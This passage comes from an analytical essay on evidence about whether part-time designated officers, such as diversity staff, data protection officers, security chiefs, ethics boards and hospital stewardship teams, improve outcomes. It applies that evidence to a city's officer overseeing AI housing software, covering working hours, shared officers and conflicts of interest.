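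The programmes that made nobody responsible did worse. After employers introduced diversity training, the odds for black women fell by 7 per cent. Scoring managers on diversity raised the odds for white women by 6 per cent and lowered them for black men by 8 per cent. Some of these programmes worked better when the employer also had a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Mentoring had no measurable effect on the odds for black women in workplaces with none of those, but raised them by about a third where somebody was responsible. Similarly, training the housing office's caseworkers to question the software may achieve little unless somebody later asks whether they do.

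### What the diversity results say about part-time roles

The committees are the best evidence for part-time responsibility. Their members normally keep their regular jobs, yet committees did better than full-time staff for black women and about as well for black men. They also did better for white women, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

But some committee members run departments that hire. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may work by getting people from different parts of a firm to take responsibility for the goal. A head of engineering who sits on one can change how engineering recruits. The city's privacy manager can't make similar changes in the benefits office, because someone else runs it. The nearest equivalent for the housing software would be a group in which the privacy manager, the head of benefits and the head of procurement review systems together.

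Affirmative action plans are closer to the case of an officer who also has another job. Federal rules required contractors to give responsibility for the plan to a staff member with authority, resources and access to top management but, as the researchers describe them, did not require a full-time post. By 2002, 63 per cent of the workplaces had a plan and only 11 per cent had full-time diversity staff. At most workplaces with a plan, whoever ran it presumably had other duties, unless head office ran it. For all three groups, plans achieved less than either committees or full-time staff. The effect on white women is also less certain than the table suggests, because it was only borderline significant once the researchers allowed for errors that carry over from one year to the next.

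That comparison is indirect, since the plan's written goals may have contributed to the result and the researchers did not record anyone's hours. They counted only full-time diversity staff, so they grouped workplaces that had a half-time diversity officer with workplaces that had none. If half-time officers do some good, the study understates the benefit of full-time staff over no officer. It cannot show how much good a half-time officer does.

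According to Kalev and colleagues, an earlier study by Edelman and Petterson (1999) found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but did expand programmes to recruit women and minorities, which increased diversity. Kalev's team therefore measured targeted recruitment separately and found that it raised the odds for each group by 10 to 14 per cent. Their figures for diversity staff exclude this effect, so a department that also started a recruitment programme would have had a larger total effect than the table shows.

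The two studies still disagree about whether staff do anything beyond starting such programmes. Kalev's team had many years of annual data, while most earlier work looked at employers at one or two points in time, so their estimate deserves more weight. But Edelman and Petterson's result is a useful warning. If the privacy manager's effect comes entirely from a quarterly error check, a manager who never gets the check started will have no effect.

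The remaining worry about the 2006 study is that an event such as a looming lawsuit could prompt employers both to appoint diversity staff and to promote more women. The researchers added markers for the two and three years before each adoption, when such an event might already have had an effect, and their estimates barely changed. Results were also similar when they dropped employers that never adopted a given programme. Programmes worked no better for early adopters, whom other sociologists regard as the most committed, than for late ones, who may have been copying their competitors. This counts against the sceptical view that such offices help only at employers who already mean well.

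These checks can't rule out that a new chief executive set up a committee and changed hiring in the same year. The federal data also combine every management job above first-line supervisor, so the women and black men may have reached only the lowest of those jobs. The personnel managers had to remember or look up dates that were sometimes decades old, although the results held when the researchers used only data from 1990 on. Even with these limits, this is the strongest evidence that making somebody responsible changes outcomes beyond the paperwork.

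### Data protection officers

Privacy research has no evidence as strong. The largest recent study is *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. CNIL analysed a January 2024 survey of 3,625 DPOs and interviewed ten DPOs whom their professional association had put forward.

The officers reported four benefits: winning tenders, avoiding fines, avoiding data breaches and managing data more cheaply. Forty-two per cent reported a benefit in winning tenders, rising to 50 per cent among those whose company regularly consulted them. In the interviews, one officer said that after phishing training the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21 to 5 per cent. Another credited compliance with saving €400,000 in server costs at a company with revenue of €150 million.

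The phishing figure is the most interesting of these because it describes a change in behaviour, but it comes from a single company that the officers' own association helped to select. The tender benefit fits the sceptics' view at least as well as the defenders'. A buyer who sees a DPO on the bid takes it as a sign that the company can be trusted, so the company benefits before the officer has done anything. The higher figure among regularly consulted officers may mean that active officers bring in more business, or that officers whom managers listen to think better of their own work.

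CNIL's respondents were judging their own value, and the survey covered no companies without a DPO. Officers were more likely to report benefits in larger companies and in those that treated compliance as an opportunity. CNIL reads this as a return on investment, because the companies that give their DPOs the most resources also gain the most. But officers who spend more than 70 per cent of their time on the role typically work in large companies, which have more to gain from winning tenders and protecting their reputation. CNIL used principal component analysis, which shows which answers tend to go together but not whether one causes another. The reported benefits also all go to the company. The study did not measure outcomes that might matter more to the people whose data a company handles, such as whether it deleted their medical records on time.

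### Security executives and data breaches

Information security looks like a more promising source of evidence because breaches are real harms and companies often have to disclose them. Researchers have matched breach records with data on the executives in charge of technology at hundreds of large firms. Most of these studies cover the chief information officer (CIO) or other executives with technical training. Few cover the chief information security officer (CISO), whose job is closer to that of a designated officer.

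Using data from 2003 to 2008, Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, found that firms with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach. So were firms that paid the IT executive a higher salary, or bonuses and stock awards closer to or above those of other executives. *Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status*, a poster of early results by Kwon, Rees and Wang, drew on 232 breaches at public companies. Having an IT executive in the top team was associated with about 30 per cent lower odds of a breach, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. The association was stronger for weaknesses in IT controls, which companies must report under US accounting law, with the odds about half as high.

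Two papers by Haislip, Lim and Pinsker reached opposite results about chief executives with IT expertise. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021) found that companies with such chief executives reported fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017, and that companies with a CIO in the top team had fewer breaches of every type. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (2017), which covered 2005 to 2013, found that companies with such chief executives reported more breaches. It also found that companies with a technology committee on the board had nearly three times the odds of reporting a breach, and that having a CIO made no difference.

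The samples help explain how results can flip like this. The 2017 paper had only 127 breaches in 9,633 company-years, a rate of 1.3 per cent. About five of those breaches occurred at companies with a technology committee, and about four at companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise. A few more or fewer incidents would change the finding. No company with both a technology committee and an IT-trained chief executive or chief financial officer reported a breach, and the paper takes this as some evidence of prevention. But those two groups covered only 15 and 25 company-years, and at the average rate they would have had about half a breach combined.

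#### More breaches or better detection

Haislip and colleagues had predicted the surprising result in their 2017 paper, reasoning that chief executives who understand IT, and boards with a technology committee, monitor systems more closely and so find and report more breaches. Finance chiefs work closer to the controls and prevent breaches, which would explain why companies with IT-trained finance chiefs reported fewer.

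A security officer may well reduce the number of breaches a company suffers while increasing the number it reports. Suppose two companies each face ten attempted break-ins a year. One has no head of security, suffers all ten and notices two. The other has a good one, who stops four and notices five of the remaining six. If both companies report every breach they notice, a researcher who counts reports would see five at the protected company and two at the other, and would wrongly conclude that the head of security had made things worse.

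Any result can then look like success, because more reported breaches can be read as better detection and fewer as better prevention. Haislip's team made their predictions before they saw the results, which makes their reading more credible, but their later finding on chief executives was in the opposite direction. They also acknowledged in 2017 that they could not rule out the simpler explanation that companies with IT-trained chief executives or technology committees suffer more breaches.

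The city will have the same problem. If the privacy manager persuades the benefits office to compare error rates by language, the city will soon find many wrongful refusals it used to miss, and the software will look worse on paper in the officer's first year. To judge the officer, the city would have to count errors in a way that doesn't depend on how hard the officer looks, such as having a second team re-decide a random sample of old applications.

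#### Breaches that create officers

A company may also hire a security chief because it suffered a breach. Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, studied American firms breached between 2009 and 2015 and found that some responded by reorganising their security and hiring a CISO. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) matched breach records to job advertisements and found that breached firms advertised significantly more security jobs in the following quarters. They also advertised for public relations staff, and did so sooner. As a check, the paper applied the same test to data breaches that did not involve computers.

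According to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, firms with past breaches are more likely to write IT oversight into the charter of the board's audit committee. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics studied 348 firms from 2008 to 2016 and linked breaches caused by flaws in a firm's own systems to the forced departure of its CIO. Gao (2023) found in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* that large American companies were more likely to add a CISO to the top team if others in their industry had done so.

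Simply comparing companies that have security chiefs with those that don't is misleading. If companies hire security chiefs because criminals have already broken in, then companies with chiefs will have worse records on average, however good the chiefs are.

*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral dissertation, shows how large this effect can be. It covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, most kinds of extra oversight, such as specialised committees and directors with technical backgrounds, were associated with more breaches. When Frank compared each company with itself over time, as Kalev's team had done with workplaces, companies had fewer breaches once they had a cybersecurity committee. She concludes that many firms strengthen their oversight only after an incident.

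Her second result probably overstates the committees' effect, though. Breaches are rare, at about 1.5 for every 100 company-years in her data. Suppose a company has a breach, sets up a committee the next year and then, like the vast majority of companies in any year, has no breach. The company's record has improved, and the committee appears to be the reason, even if it never met. Comparing a company with its own past does not remove the effect of the bad year that prompted the change.

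Changes over time might help to tell these explanations apart. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, also found more reported breaches at firms with a technology committee, and traced the link mostly to young committees. As a committee became more established, its firm was less likely to suffer a breach. This pattern would appear if new committees found old problems, or if boards set up committees in a panic after an attack. The later improvement fits a committee that eventually helps, but it would also appear if the firm's bad luck had ended.

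The most recent of these studies, *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026), suggests that the effect depends on the organisation's size. Among Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, having a chief executive with a background in IT, or directors with ties to technology firms, reduced the likelihood of a breach more in larger companies than in smaller ones. Even the smaller companies were very big, so the finding provides little evidence about a town council.

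The most consistent evidence concerns rank. Kwon's team and the later Haislip paper both found fewer breaches where the top team included the person in charge of IT. But that person is a senior executive whose main job is technology and who has a large staff and budget. Companies that take security seriously may also be more likely to promote their IT chiefs. The evidence gives the privacy manager a reason to ask for a seat at the meetings where the city's leaders decide on purchases, but it does not show that a privacy manager without that seat would achieve anything.

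### Research ethics boards

Institutional review boards should be the part-time bodies most likely to change outcomes, because they can stop a study. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of these boards and found none that measured effectiveness.

*Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) points out that studies of who sits on a board, how long its reviews take or how often it agrees with other boards cannot show whether it protects anyone unless they also collect data on the welfare and rights of research participants.

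Such data are hard to interpret. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania point out that it is easier to document harm that occurred than harm that a board prevented. There is also no obvious comparison group, because most federally funded studies must go through a board and few similar studies go ahead without one. A government would create the same problem if it required every agency to have an AI officer from the same day. If it phased the requirement in by region, researchers could at least compare the early regions with the late ones.

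Board meetings are better documented. Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews by 20 boards at ten large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. In 88 per cent of reviews, the boards asked for changes to the consent form, which tells participants what they are agreeing to. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21 per cent of reviews did not discuss how to reduce that risk.

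This pattern fits a sceptic's view that a committee corrects the document in front of it and spends less time on the danger. Looking only at the meetings may understate the boards' work, because staff often examine a proposal first and may settle some questions before members see it. The boards also often asked for changes to the design of the research. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* criticises them for this, since many people consider design to be outside their remit, but these part-time members did change what researchers did. It is unknown whether this made participants safer.

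The US government does not know how well review boards protect people either. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how two agencies supervise about 2,300 boards. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed to carry out three or four routine inspections a year, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 133. At the FDA's pace, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. The inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how well board reviews protect people.

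One of GAO's four recommendations was that the agencies bring experts together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness and use those methods as appropriate. In October 2023 SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee on research protections, advised relying in the short term on existing inspections, accreditation and peer review. All of these mainly assess a board's procedures. A public meeting followed a year later. By December 2025 GAO had closed this recommendation as implemented, although the department had adopted no new measure. The other three remained open. OHRP had not completed the risk assessment it would use to decide how many boards to inspect, and the department said staff cuts were slowing the work.

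The record of that meeting, OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), explains why the experts were stuck. They discussed checking studies after approval, accrediting boards, asking participants about their experience and judging the quality of the boards' deliberations. An accreditation body presented a survey in which 73 per cent of responding administrators thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. Only 103 of the 253 administrators replied, and all of them worked at accredited organisations, so this evidence has the same weakness as the French officers' reports.

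Luke Gelinas, who chairs a commercial review board, argued at the meeting against judging boards by whether participants come to harm. Bad luck or a researcher's mistake can hurt someone in a study that a careful board approved, and a careless board may approve a dangerous study in which nobody happens to be hurt. He is right about single studies, but luck matters less over thousands of them. A researcher who could compare careful and careless boards on that scale would learn a lot, if the boards reviewed similar studies.

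### How large an effect to expect

In these fields, only the diversity research links a designated role to a result beyond paperwork with a reasonably convincing comparison, so it is the best guide to what an AI officer might achieve. Suppose the privacy manager reduced wrongful refusals by about the same proportion as full-time diversity staff raised the odds for women and black men. A 10 per cent fall in the odds of wrongful refusal would lower the error rate for eligible applicants with translated documents from 9 in 100 to a little over 8. Some families would keep their housing, but most of the gap with the overall rate of 3 in 100 would remain.

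This is a guess by analogy, and it could be wrong in either direction. Changing who gets promoted means changing the habits of many managers, whereas a supplier can sometimes correct a faulty system for every applicant at once. But an employer can easily see who its managers are, while a benefits office has to decide a case again to find out whether a refusal was wrong.

An effect of this size would also be nearly impossible for one city to detect. To distinguish an error rate of 9 in 100 from 8 in 100 with reasonable confidence, it would have to recheck about 12,000 eligible applicants' files from before the appointment and as many from after it. Most cities do not have that many applicants with translated documents. The officer could be preventing some errors even if the city's measured error rate did not fall, or the rate could fall by chance and the officer could get the credit. Sixty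 cities that used the same software and rechecked their files in the same way might be able to settle the question by pooling their results.

The evidence does not support stronger claims for the role, or the claim that it is only for show. Late adopters of diversity programmes got results as good as those of early adopters, which is hard to explain if such offices exist only for appearance. But the plans, which most workplaces probably left to somebody with other duties, had the smallest effects. None of these studies compared officers working a few hours a week with half-time or full-time ones, and the breach studies recorded executives' rank and training but not how much of their week they spent on security.

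## How much working time the role needs

Few rules for designated officers mention hours, and the GDPR leaves each employer to decide how much time its DPO needs. Twenty-five data protection authorities jointly investigated those decisions in 2023, mostly through questionnaires. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports their combined results.

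### The time European officers have

The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 completed questionnaires. Organisations completed 15,108 of these (86 per cent) and officers completed 2,382, so most replies were employers' accounts of how they treated their own officers. The EDPB accepts that employers may have described themselves more favourably than their officers would have, and the answers suggest they did. An average of 61 per cent of organisations said they followed their officer's opinions "very well", while 47 per cent of officers said their opinions were followed that well. Most countries questioned only one of the two groups, so part of this gap may come from differences between countries.

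The averages also need care because the EDPB gave each authority's results equal weight, although one authority had 10 replies and another had 10,257. The headline figure, that 46 per cent of DPOs worked full time, is therefore a median of national percentages, which ranged from 8 to 83 per cent. At the median, 34 per cent of DPOs served several organisations at once.

"Full time" also seems to have been used loosely. The authorities asked how much of their working time officers employed full time could give to the role. Among the officers who answered for themselves, only 22 per cent on average could give it more than nine-tenths of their time, and about 25 per cent could give it a fifth or less. Nearly 9 per cent had less than a twentieth, or under two hours a week. The organisations' answers were more favourable, with 35 per cent above nine-tenths and 20 per cent at a fifth or less.

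These figures do not show whether an officer with two hours a week works for a village library or a hospital, because the questionnaire did not cover the organisation's size or the data it handled. The French regulator's slightly newer survey, from January 2024, helps a little, since it found that the officers with the most time worked mainly in large companies.

The EDPS's separate survey of the EU's own institutions, *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024), found that 19 of 69 DPOs did the job full time. Twenty-one had no staff to help them, and another 27 had help amounting to less than one full-time colleague. Only 39 thought their resources were sufficient. The EDPS concluded that the officers' main problem was a lack of resources, including a lack of time for those who worked part-time. Forty-one also spent time handling people's requests to exercise their data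 rights, which the EDPS regards as the institution's own task.

Public bodies seem to give their DPOs fewer resources than companies do. In the six countries where regulators questioned only public bodies, an average of 66 per cent of respondents judged the officer's resources sufficient, against 91 per cent in the four that questioned only private ones. Those are different countries, but Belgium surveyed both sectors and found the same pattern, with 61 per cent of public respondents reporting insufficient resources, against 33 per cent of private ones. Public-sector DPOs were also less likely to have a deputy (36 against 56 per cent) or a budget (27 against 57 per cent). The city's privacy manager therefore works in the sector that is less likely to fund a DPO, even though the law is more likely to require one there.

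Training also takes time. At the median, 25 per cent of DPOs received more than 32 hours a year and nearly 10 per cent received 25 to 32 hours, so roughly two-thirds received 24 hours or fewer. In the EU institutions, 39 of the 69 DPOs received 16 hours or fewer. The EDPB worried that learning the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act, might alone take more time than many DPOs now get for all their training.

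The EDPB still called the overall results encouraging, since most respondents thought that the officer had the means to do the job. That fairly reflects the answers, but an officer who has never had time to examine a system closely may not know what an examination would have found, and may sincerely report that two hours a week is enough.

### Whether more time gives better results

The European regulators asked about hours and opinions but did not measure what officers with more time achieved. Hospitals provide more direct evidence because they have part-time overseers, count their time in full-time equivalents (FTE, where 1.0 is one person working full time), and sometimes record patient outcomes.

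One such role is antibiotic stewardship. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so many hospitals have a small team, typically an infection specialist and a pharmacist, that reviews colleagues' prescriptions and suggests changes. The specialist usually spends most of the week on other work. Like a DPO, the team mostly advises. *Essential Resources and Strategies for Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (Doernberg, Abbo and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey answered by 244 American programmes. When the team and the treating doctors disagreed, 57 per cent of programmes left the decision to the doctors, and only 2 per cent let the team overrule them.

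Doernberg and colleagues asked whether each programme had, in the previous two years, demonstrated cost savings, lower antibiotic use or fewer resistant infections. Eighty-five per cent had demonstrated at least one. After adjustment for hospital size and some other differences, each additional 0.5 FTE of doctor and pharmacist time was associated with 1.48 times the odds of demonstrating an effect. For a programme with an 85 per cent chance, that would correspond to a chance of about 89 per cent with the extra time. The margin of error ran from 1.06 to 2.07 times the odds, so the true link could be very weak or fairly strong.

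The extra staff time seems to have helped mainly by allowing teams to look at more cases. Some teams review individual prescriptions after a doctor has started treatment and tell the doctor what they would change. Of the programmes with less than 0.5 FTE in total, 60 per cent did this, compared with 86 per cent of those with 0.5 to 1.0 FTE and at least 90 per cent of those with more. Once the researchers accounted for these reviews, the link between staffing and results was no longer statistically significant.

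If a designated role were only for show, as sceptics claim, more hours should mostly produce more paperwork. Here, more hours were associated with more checking of real decisions. Among programmes that did not do the reviews, 84 per cent blamed a lack of doctors' or pharmacists' time. But 42 per cent also said the reviews did not appear to be a priority for the hospital, as sceptics would expect. In some hospitals, that low priority probably caused the shortage of hours.

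The survey is weak evidence of cause and effect. Only 12 per cent of the 1,989 people invited replied, though many of the rest may not have worked in stewardship. The programmes reported their own success, and nobody checked. Hospitals may also give more staff to teams that have already saved them money. Demonstrating an effect also takes time, so a pharmacist with half a day a week might improve prescribing but have no hours left to produce the figures that show it.

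#### How much time hospitals think they need

The newest review of stewardship staffing is *Human resources for antimicrobial stewardship* (Pumtong, Anuratpanich and colleagues, 2026). It found 50 relevant studies, seven of which reported full-time equivalents (FTE). Pooling those seven, it estimated that specialist doctors gave stewardship 0.10 FTE in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 0.46 FTE, less than half a post, in hospitals with more than 1,000. Pharmacists gave 0.24 and 1.50 FTE respectively.

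These numbers describe how hospitals staff their stewardship teams. Pumtong and colleagues did not test whether better-staffed teams had better results, and they warn against using their averages as benchmarks. All seven studies came from rich countries, most were of medium or low quality, and many did not define what counted as stewardship time. The averages may also be too high, because the pattern of published results suggested that some studies were missing, probably those from less well-staffed hospitals.

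Several groups have estimated how much time an antimicrobial stewardship team should have, using very different methods. The Dutch report *Human resources required for antimicrobial stewardship teams* surveyed 14 hospital teams and then sought a consensus. Morris, Rennert-May and colleagues (2018), in *Rationale and development of a business case for antimicrobial stewardship programs*, extrapolated Canadian figures from infection control, and conceded that the result was closer to expert opinion. Doernberg's group combined the staffing respondents had with the staffing they said they needed. Manice, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, compared American children's hospitals that rated their staffing adequate with those that did not. The US veterans' hospitals timed staff at work in 12 facilities, according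 to ContagionLive's *antimicrobial stewardship more is better*. The table applies each result to a 300-bed hospital. It counts doctors and pharmacists together, except in the Dutch and children's hospital figures, which cover the whole team.

| Basis for the figure | FTE for 300 beds |
|---|---|
| Average that hospitals of 100 to 300 beds report | 0.5 |
| Dutch consensus, minimum for one goal in the early phase | 0.9 |
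| Canadian expert group | 1.2 |
| Doernberg's proposed minimum | 1.4 |
| Children's hospitals that call their staffing adequate (median) | 2.2 |
| Veterans' hospitals, from timed work (occupied beds) | 3.8 |

Hospital experts' highest recommendation is more than four times their lowest, even though hospitals have defined tasks, decades of practice and staff who record their time. Any precise number of hours proposed for AI officers is therefore a guess. The Dutch teams' method is a more useful guide. They added up the hours for each activity, and the total rose with the size of the hospital and the number of goals the team monitored.

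#### Infection control and the problem of counting

The older hospital evidence looks stronger because it concerns harm to patients. In the 1970s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied hospital-acquired infections in the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC). According to the CDC, researchers reviewed more than 339,000 patient records from 338 randomly chosen hospitals. *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* (Talbot, Baliga and colleagues, 2025) reports that infections fell by 32 per cent in hospitals that had one infection control nurse per 250 beds, a doctor dedicated to the programme and a system for telling surgeons their infection rates, and rose by 18 per cent in hospitals with weaker programmes or none.

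That ratio would give a hospital with 100 beds a nurse for two days a week. SENIC tested the nurse's work together with a trained doctor and a reporting system, so it doesn't show that two days were enough. Nobody can separate the effect of the nurse's hours from the effect of surgeons seeing their own results. The ratio is also out of date. Talbot and colleagues argue that bed counts alone now understate the need, because hospitals treat sicker patients and run many more services. They cite one large health system that arrived at a nurse or equivalent specialist for every 69 beds.

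Knowing the ratio did not make hospitals adopt it. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) estimated that American hospitals were preventing 9 per cent of hospital-acquired infections, up from 6 per cent, when they could have prevented 32 per cent.

Randomised trials have not settled the matter. The review *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* covers nine, all of low quality. Infections were 35 per cent lower with a team, close to the SENIC figure, but the margin of error ran from 55 per cent lower to 7 per cent higher. Nurses followed the procedures more closely where the team had a contact nurse on the wards. As in the research on privacy and ethics boards, changes in procedure are easier to show than changes in harm.

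Differences in detection also make this evidence hard to interpret. *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* reports more recorded infections in hospitals with more infection control staff per bed. It suggests that these staff find infections others would miss, or that hospitals hired them because infections were already high. Researchers studying data breaches ran into both problems when they looked at security chiefs.

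Even so, infections are much easier to count than harms from AI. An infection usually appears within days, while the patient is still in the hospital or soon after. A laboratory can often confirm it, hospitals share definitions of it, and they know roughly how many patients were at risk. SENIC's researchers could therefore count infections from old records. When the housing software wrongly refuses a family, nothing in the file marks the refusal as a mistake. A city could compare infection rates between two hospitals, but it has no obvious common unit for adding up harms from different systems, such as a wrongly refused flat and a job applicant whom a hiring tool ranked too low.

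The hospital evidence indicates that teams with more time check more cases, and that checking more cases probably helps. How much it helps, and where the benefit levels off, remains uncertain even in medicine.

### What one day a week buys

Suppose, for illustration, that the city gives the privacy manager 20 per cent of a 1,700-hour working year for the role, which is 340 hours, or about a day a week. Training takes 24 hours, near the upper end of what most European DPOs get. Routine work takes 100 hours, which is a reasonable estimate because answering 15 questions a month from colleagues, at half an hour each, would alone take 90 hours a year. In the EU institutions, 45 of the 69 DPOs received up to 20 requests for advice a month, and the others received more. This leaves 216 hours for the AI systems. With 12 high-risk systems, each gets 18 hours a year.

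Eighteen hours is a little over two working days. Reviewing error rates every quarter, at two hours a time, would use eight of them. The other ten have to cover reading the risk assessment, questions to the supplier, meetings with the office that uses the system, and anything that goes wrong. In that time, the privacy manager could ask the benefits office sensible questions and work through a moderately long assessment section by section. There would be no time to go through a sample of the software's recommendations with the caseworkers every month, the equivalent of what the better-staffed hospital teams do.

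With two systems, the officer has 108 hours for each, or about 14 working days. In that time, the same officer, still working one day a week, could test a sample of old cases and sit in on the negotiations with the supplier.

Training and routine work take up the first 124 hours no matter how much time the role gets, so the officer's share of the week matters more than it first appears.

| Share of the year given to the role | Total hours | Left for AI systems | Per system, if 2 | Per system, if 12 |
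|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | None (39 short) | None | None |
| 10% | 170 | 46 | 23 | 4 |
| 20% | 340 | 216 | 108 | 18 |
| 50% | 850 | 726 | 363 | 61 |
| 100% | 1,700 | 1,576 | 788 | 131 |

Going from 10 to 20 per cent of working time doubles the officer's hours but gives each system nearly five times as much attention. Five per cent doesn't cover the routine work, so an officer with that much time never reaches the systems. In practice such an officer would skip the training or answer questions badly, and some European DPOs are in about that position. A small organisation would have less routine work, so the cut-off for reaching the systems would be lower, but there would still be one. Defenders of part-time roles have to worry about this cut-off, because a few more hours below it do almost no good.

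The 18 hours look worse beside the earlier estimate for a small town, which was ten days of review in the year of purchase and one day of monitoring a month. In a working year of 220 days, monitoring alone would take about 93 hours per system. Twelve systems would need about 1,113 hours, and with training and routine work the role would take 0.73 FTE before the city bought anything new. That estimate was meant to be generous, but if the true figure is half that, twelve systems still need two days a week.

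One day a week is enough for two systems once they have settled in, since monitoring them would take about 185 of the 216 hours available. It isn't enough in a year when the city buys both, because review and monitoring would then take 340 hours, leaving no time for training or questions. A part-time post can therefore be sufficient in most years but fail in the year when the organisation makes its most important decision. A city that gives the role a fixed day a week should plan to give it more time when a purchase is coming.

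### Ways to find the time

The simplest remedy is a rule that sets minimum hours, as some hospital guidance does. The veterans' hospitals' planners wanted at least 0.25 FTE for a doctor and 0.5 for a pharmacist even in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, which makes sense if part of the work does not shrink with size. Talbot and colleagues recommend a baseline of 0.5 FTE for the doctor who helps to lead infection control in a 250-bed hospital, and more where the work is complicated. They add that doctors with little paid time for the role often come across as "consultants rather than partners". The description also fits a privacy manager who receives a file on Wednesday and returns it on Friday.

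Setting a minimum number of hours by an organisation's size would repeat the mistake of counting beds, because a small agency may run ten high-risk systems and a large one none. A better rule would set a basic allowance and add hours for each system, with extra in the year of purchase. It should also define what the hours are for, since an employer could otherwise reach the minimum by counting time the officer already spends on records requests. Duties tend to expand without a matching increase in hours. Among the 62 children's hospitals that responded to Manice and colleagues, 31 had extended stewardship to outpatients, and only 11 of those had any paid time for it.

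The EDPB has not proposed a specific amount of working time. It recommends that employers analyse what their DPO needs case by case and be "ready to show their work", which takes little effort and at least gives regulators an analysis they can ask to see. I expect a written budget like the one above would embarrass some employers into adding hours, though nobody has tested this.

The EDPB's members worried about DPOs without deputies, because work stops when the officer is ill, on leave or gone. A few organisations admitted having no DPO although the law required one, and one of the excuses was that the last DPO had quit and they could not find a replacement. Splitting the city's 340 hours between two people would take another 24 hours of training and some time for handovers, leaving at most 192 hours for the systems. That is a small loss for year-round cover, provided that the deputy knows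 the files and the employer gives them hours for the work.

**One officer for several small bodies.** Sharing an officer saves the most time where fixed tasks, such as training, take up the largest share of the hours. Suppose six towns have two high-risk systems each, and each town can spare 10 per cent of one person. Separately, each officer has 46 hours for AI systems, or 23 a system. If the towns pool their money, they can employ one officer for 60 per cent of the year, or 1,020 hours. That person trains once and still does 100 hours of routine work for each town, which leaves 396 hours, or 33 a system. If the officer spends 100 hours on training instead of 24, there are still 27 hours for each system, and the towns get someone who knows much more.

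The gain is far larger if the towns use the same software, since the officer then reads the supplier's documents only once. Hospitals have tried something similar for scarce specialists. *The use of telehealth-supported stewardship activities* (Livorsi, Sherlock and colleagues, 2023) describes an infection specialist who held virtual meetings three times a week with three veterans' hospitals that had none on site.

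A shared officer lacks an insider's local knowledge, so each town still needs someone to tell the officer about planned purchases and known problems. That person needs a little working time for this too.

About 30 per cent of DPOs in the European inquiry were external. An outside firm can offer training, cover for absences and experience from many clients, which a small town would struggle to buy for itself. But the firm earns more by adding clients than by spending longer on each. Several authorities told the EDPB they were concerned that external DPOs had taken on too many, and the EDPB suggests that organisations may need to check how many clients an external DPO has. An officer with 40 clients and a 1,700-hour year has 42 hours for each, including training and travel. That is a quarter of the time the town's own officer would have at 10 per cent. For AI, the contract should also state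 the number of hours and how many high-risk systems they must cover, because a low annual fee for "AI officer services" may buy only a name to put on the form.

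## Whether the officer can say no

Suppose the housing software has a serious fault because the supplier never tested it on applicants with translated documents. The contract is due to be signed on Friday, and the privacy manager approves the risk assessment anyway. Giving the manager more working time might not have prevented this.

The manager may have written the assessment or picked the software, and so be judging their own work. Someone senior may have ordered the approval or hinted at the consequences of refusing. The manager may have been captured, working beside the benefits office for so long that they have adopted its aims and sincerely think faster decisions are worth the risk. Or the manager may be rubber-stamping, without having read as far as the part about testing.

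A second job makes oversight more likely to fail, for four reasons. It can put the officer in charge of the decisions they must review. It gives the employer another salary, promotion and workload to use as leverage. It brings colleagues, targets and loyalties that can compete with the oversight role. It also takes up time the officer needs to read the files. These problems need different remedies. Protection from dismissal helps an officer who is under orders, but not one who never opens the file.

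### Judging one's own decisions

The GDPR bars a DPO's other duties from creating a conflict of interests but does not define the term. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined it in a dispute at X-FAB Dresden, a German company. According to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023), an employee known as FC had worked there since 1993 and chaired the works council, which represents staff to management. From 2015 he was also DPO for X-FAB and other companies in its group. X-FAB later removed him as DPO, arguing that the two positions conflicted.

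In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU held that a DPO can in principle have other duties. A conflict may exist, however, if those duties would have the DPO determine the purposes and means of processing personal data, that is, why and how the organisation uses the data. National courts must decide case by case, taking account of the organisation's structure and internal policies.

Germany's Federal Labour Court applied this test in June 2023 and ruled against FC. A works council decides which staff data to request from the employer and how to handle them, so as DPO its chair would be monitoring his own decisions. FC represented the staff, so the conflict did not come from closeness to management.

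Whether another job conflicts with the DPO role depends on what that job decides, whatever its rank or hours. The city's privacy manager can probably answer records requests and still be DPO. If the same person also chose the housing software, or set the score below which it recommends refusal, the roles would conflict even if that work took one afternoon.

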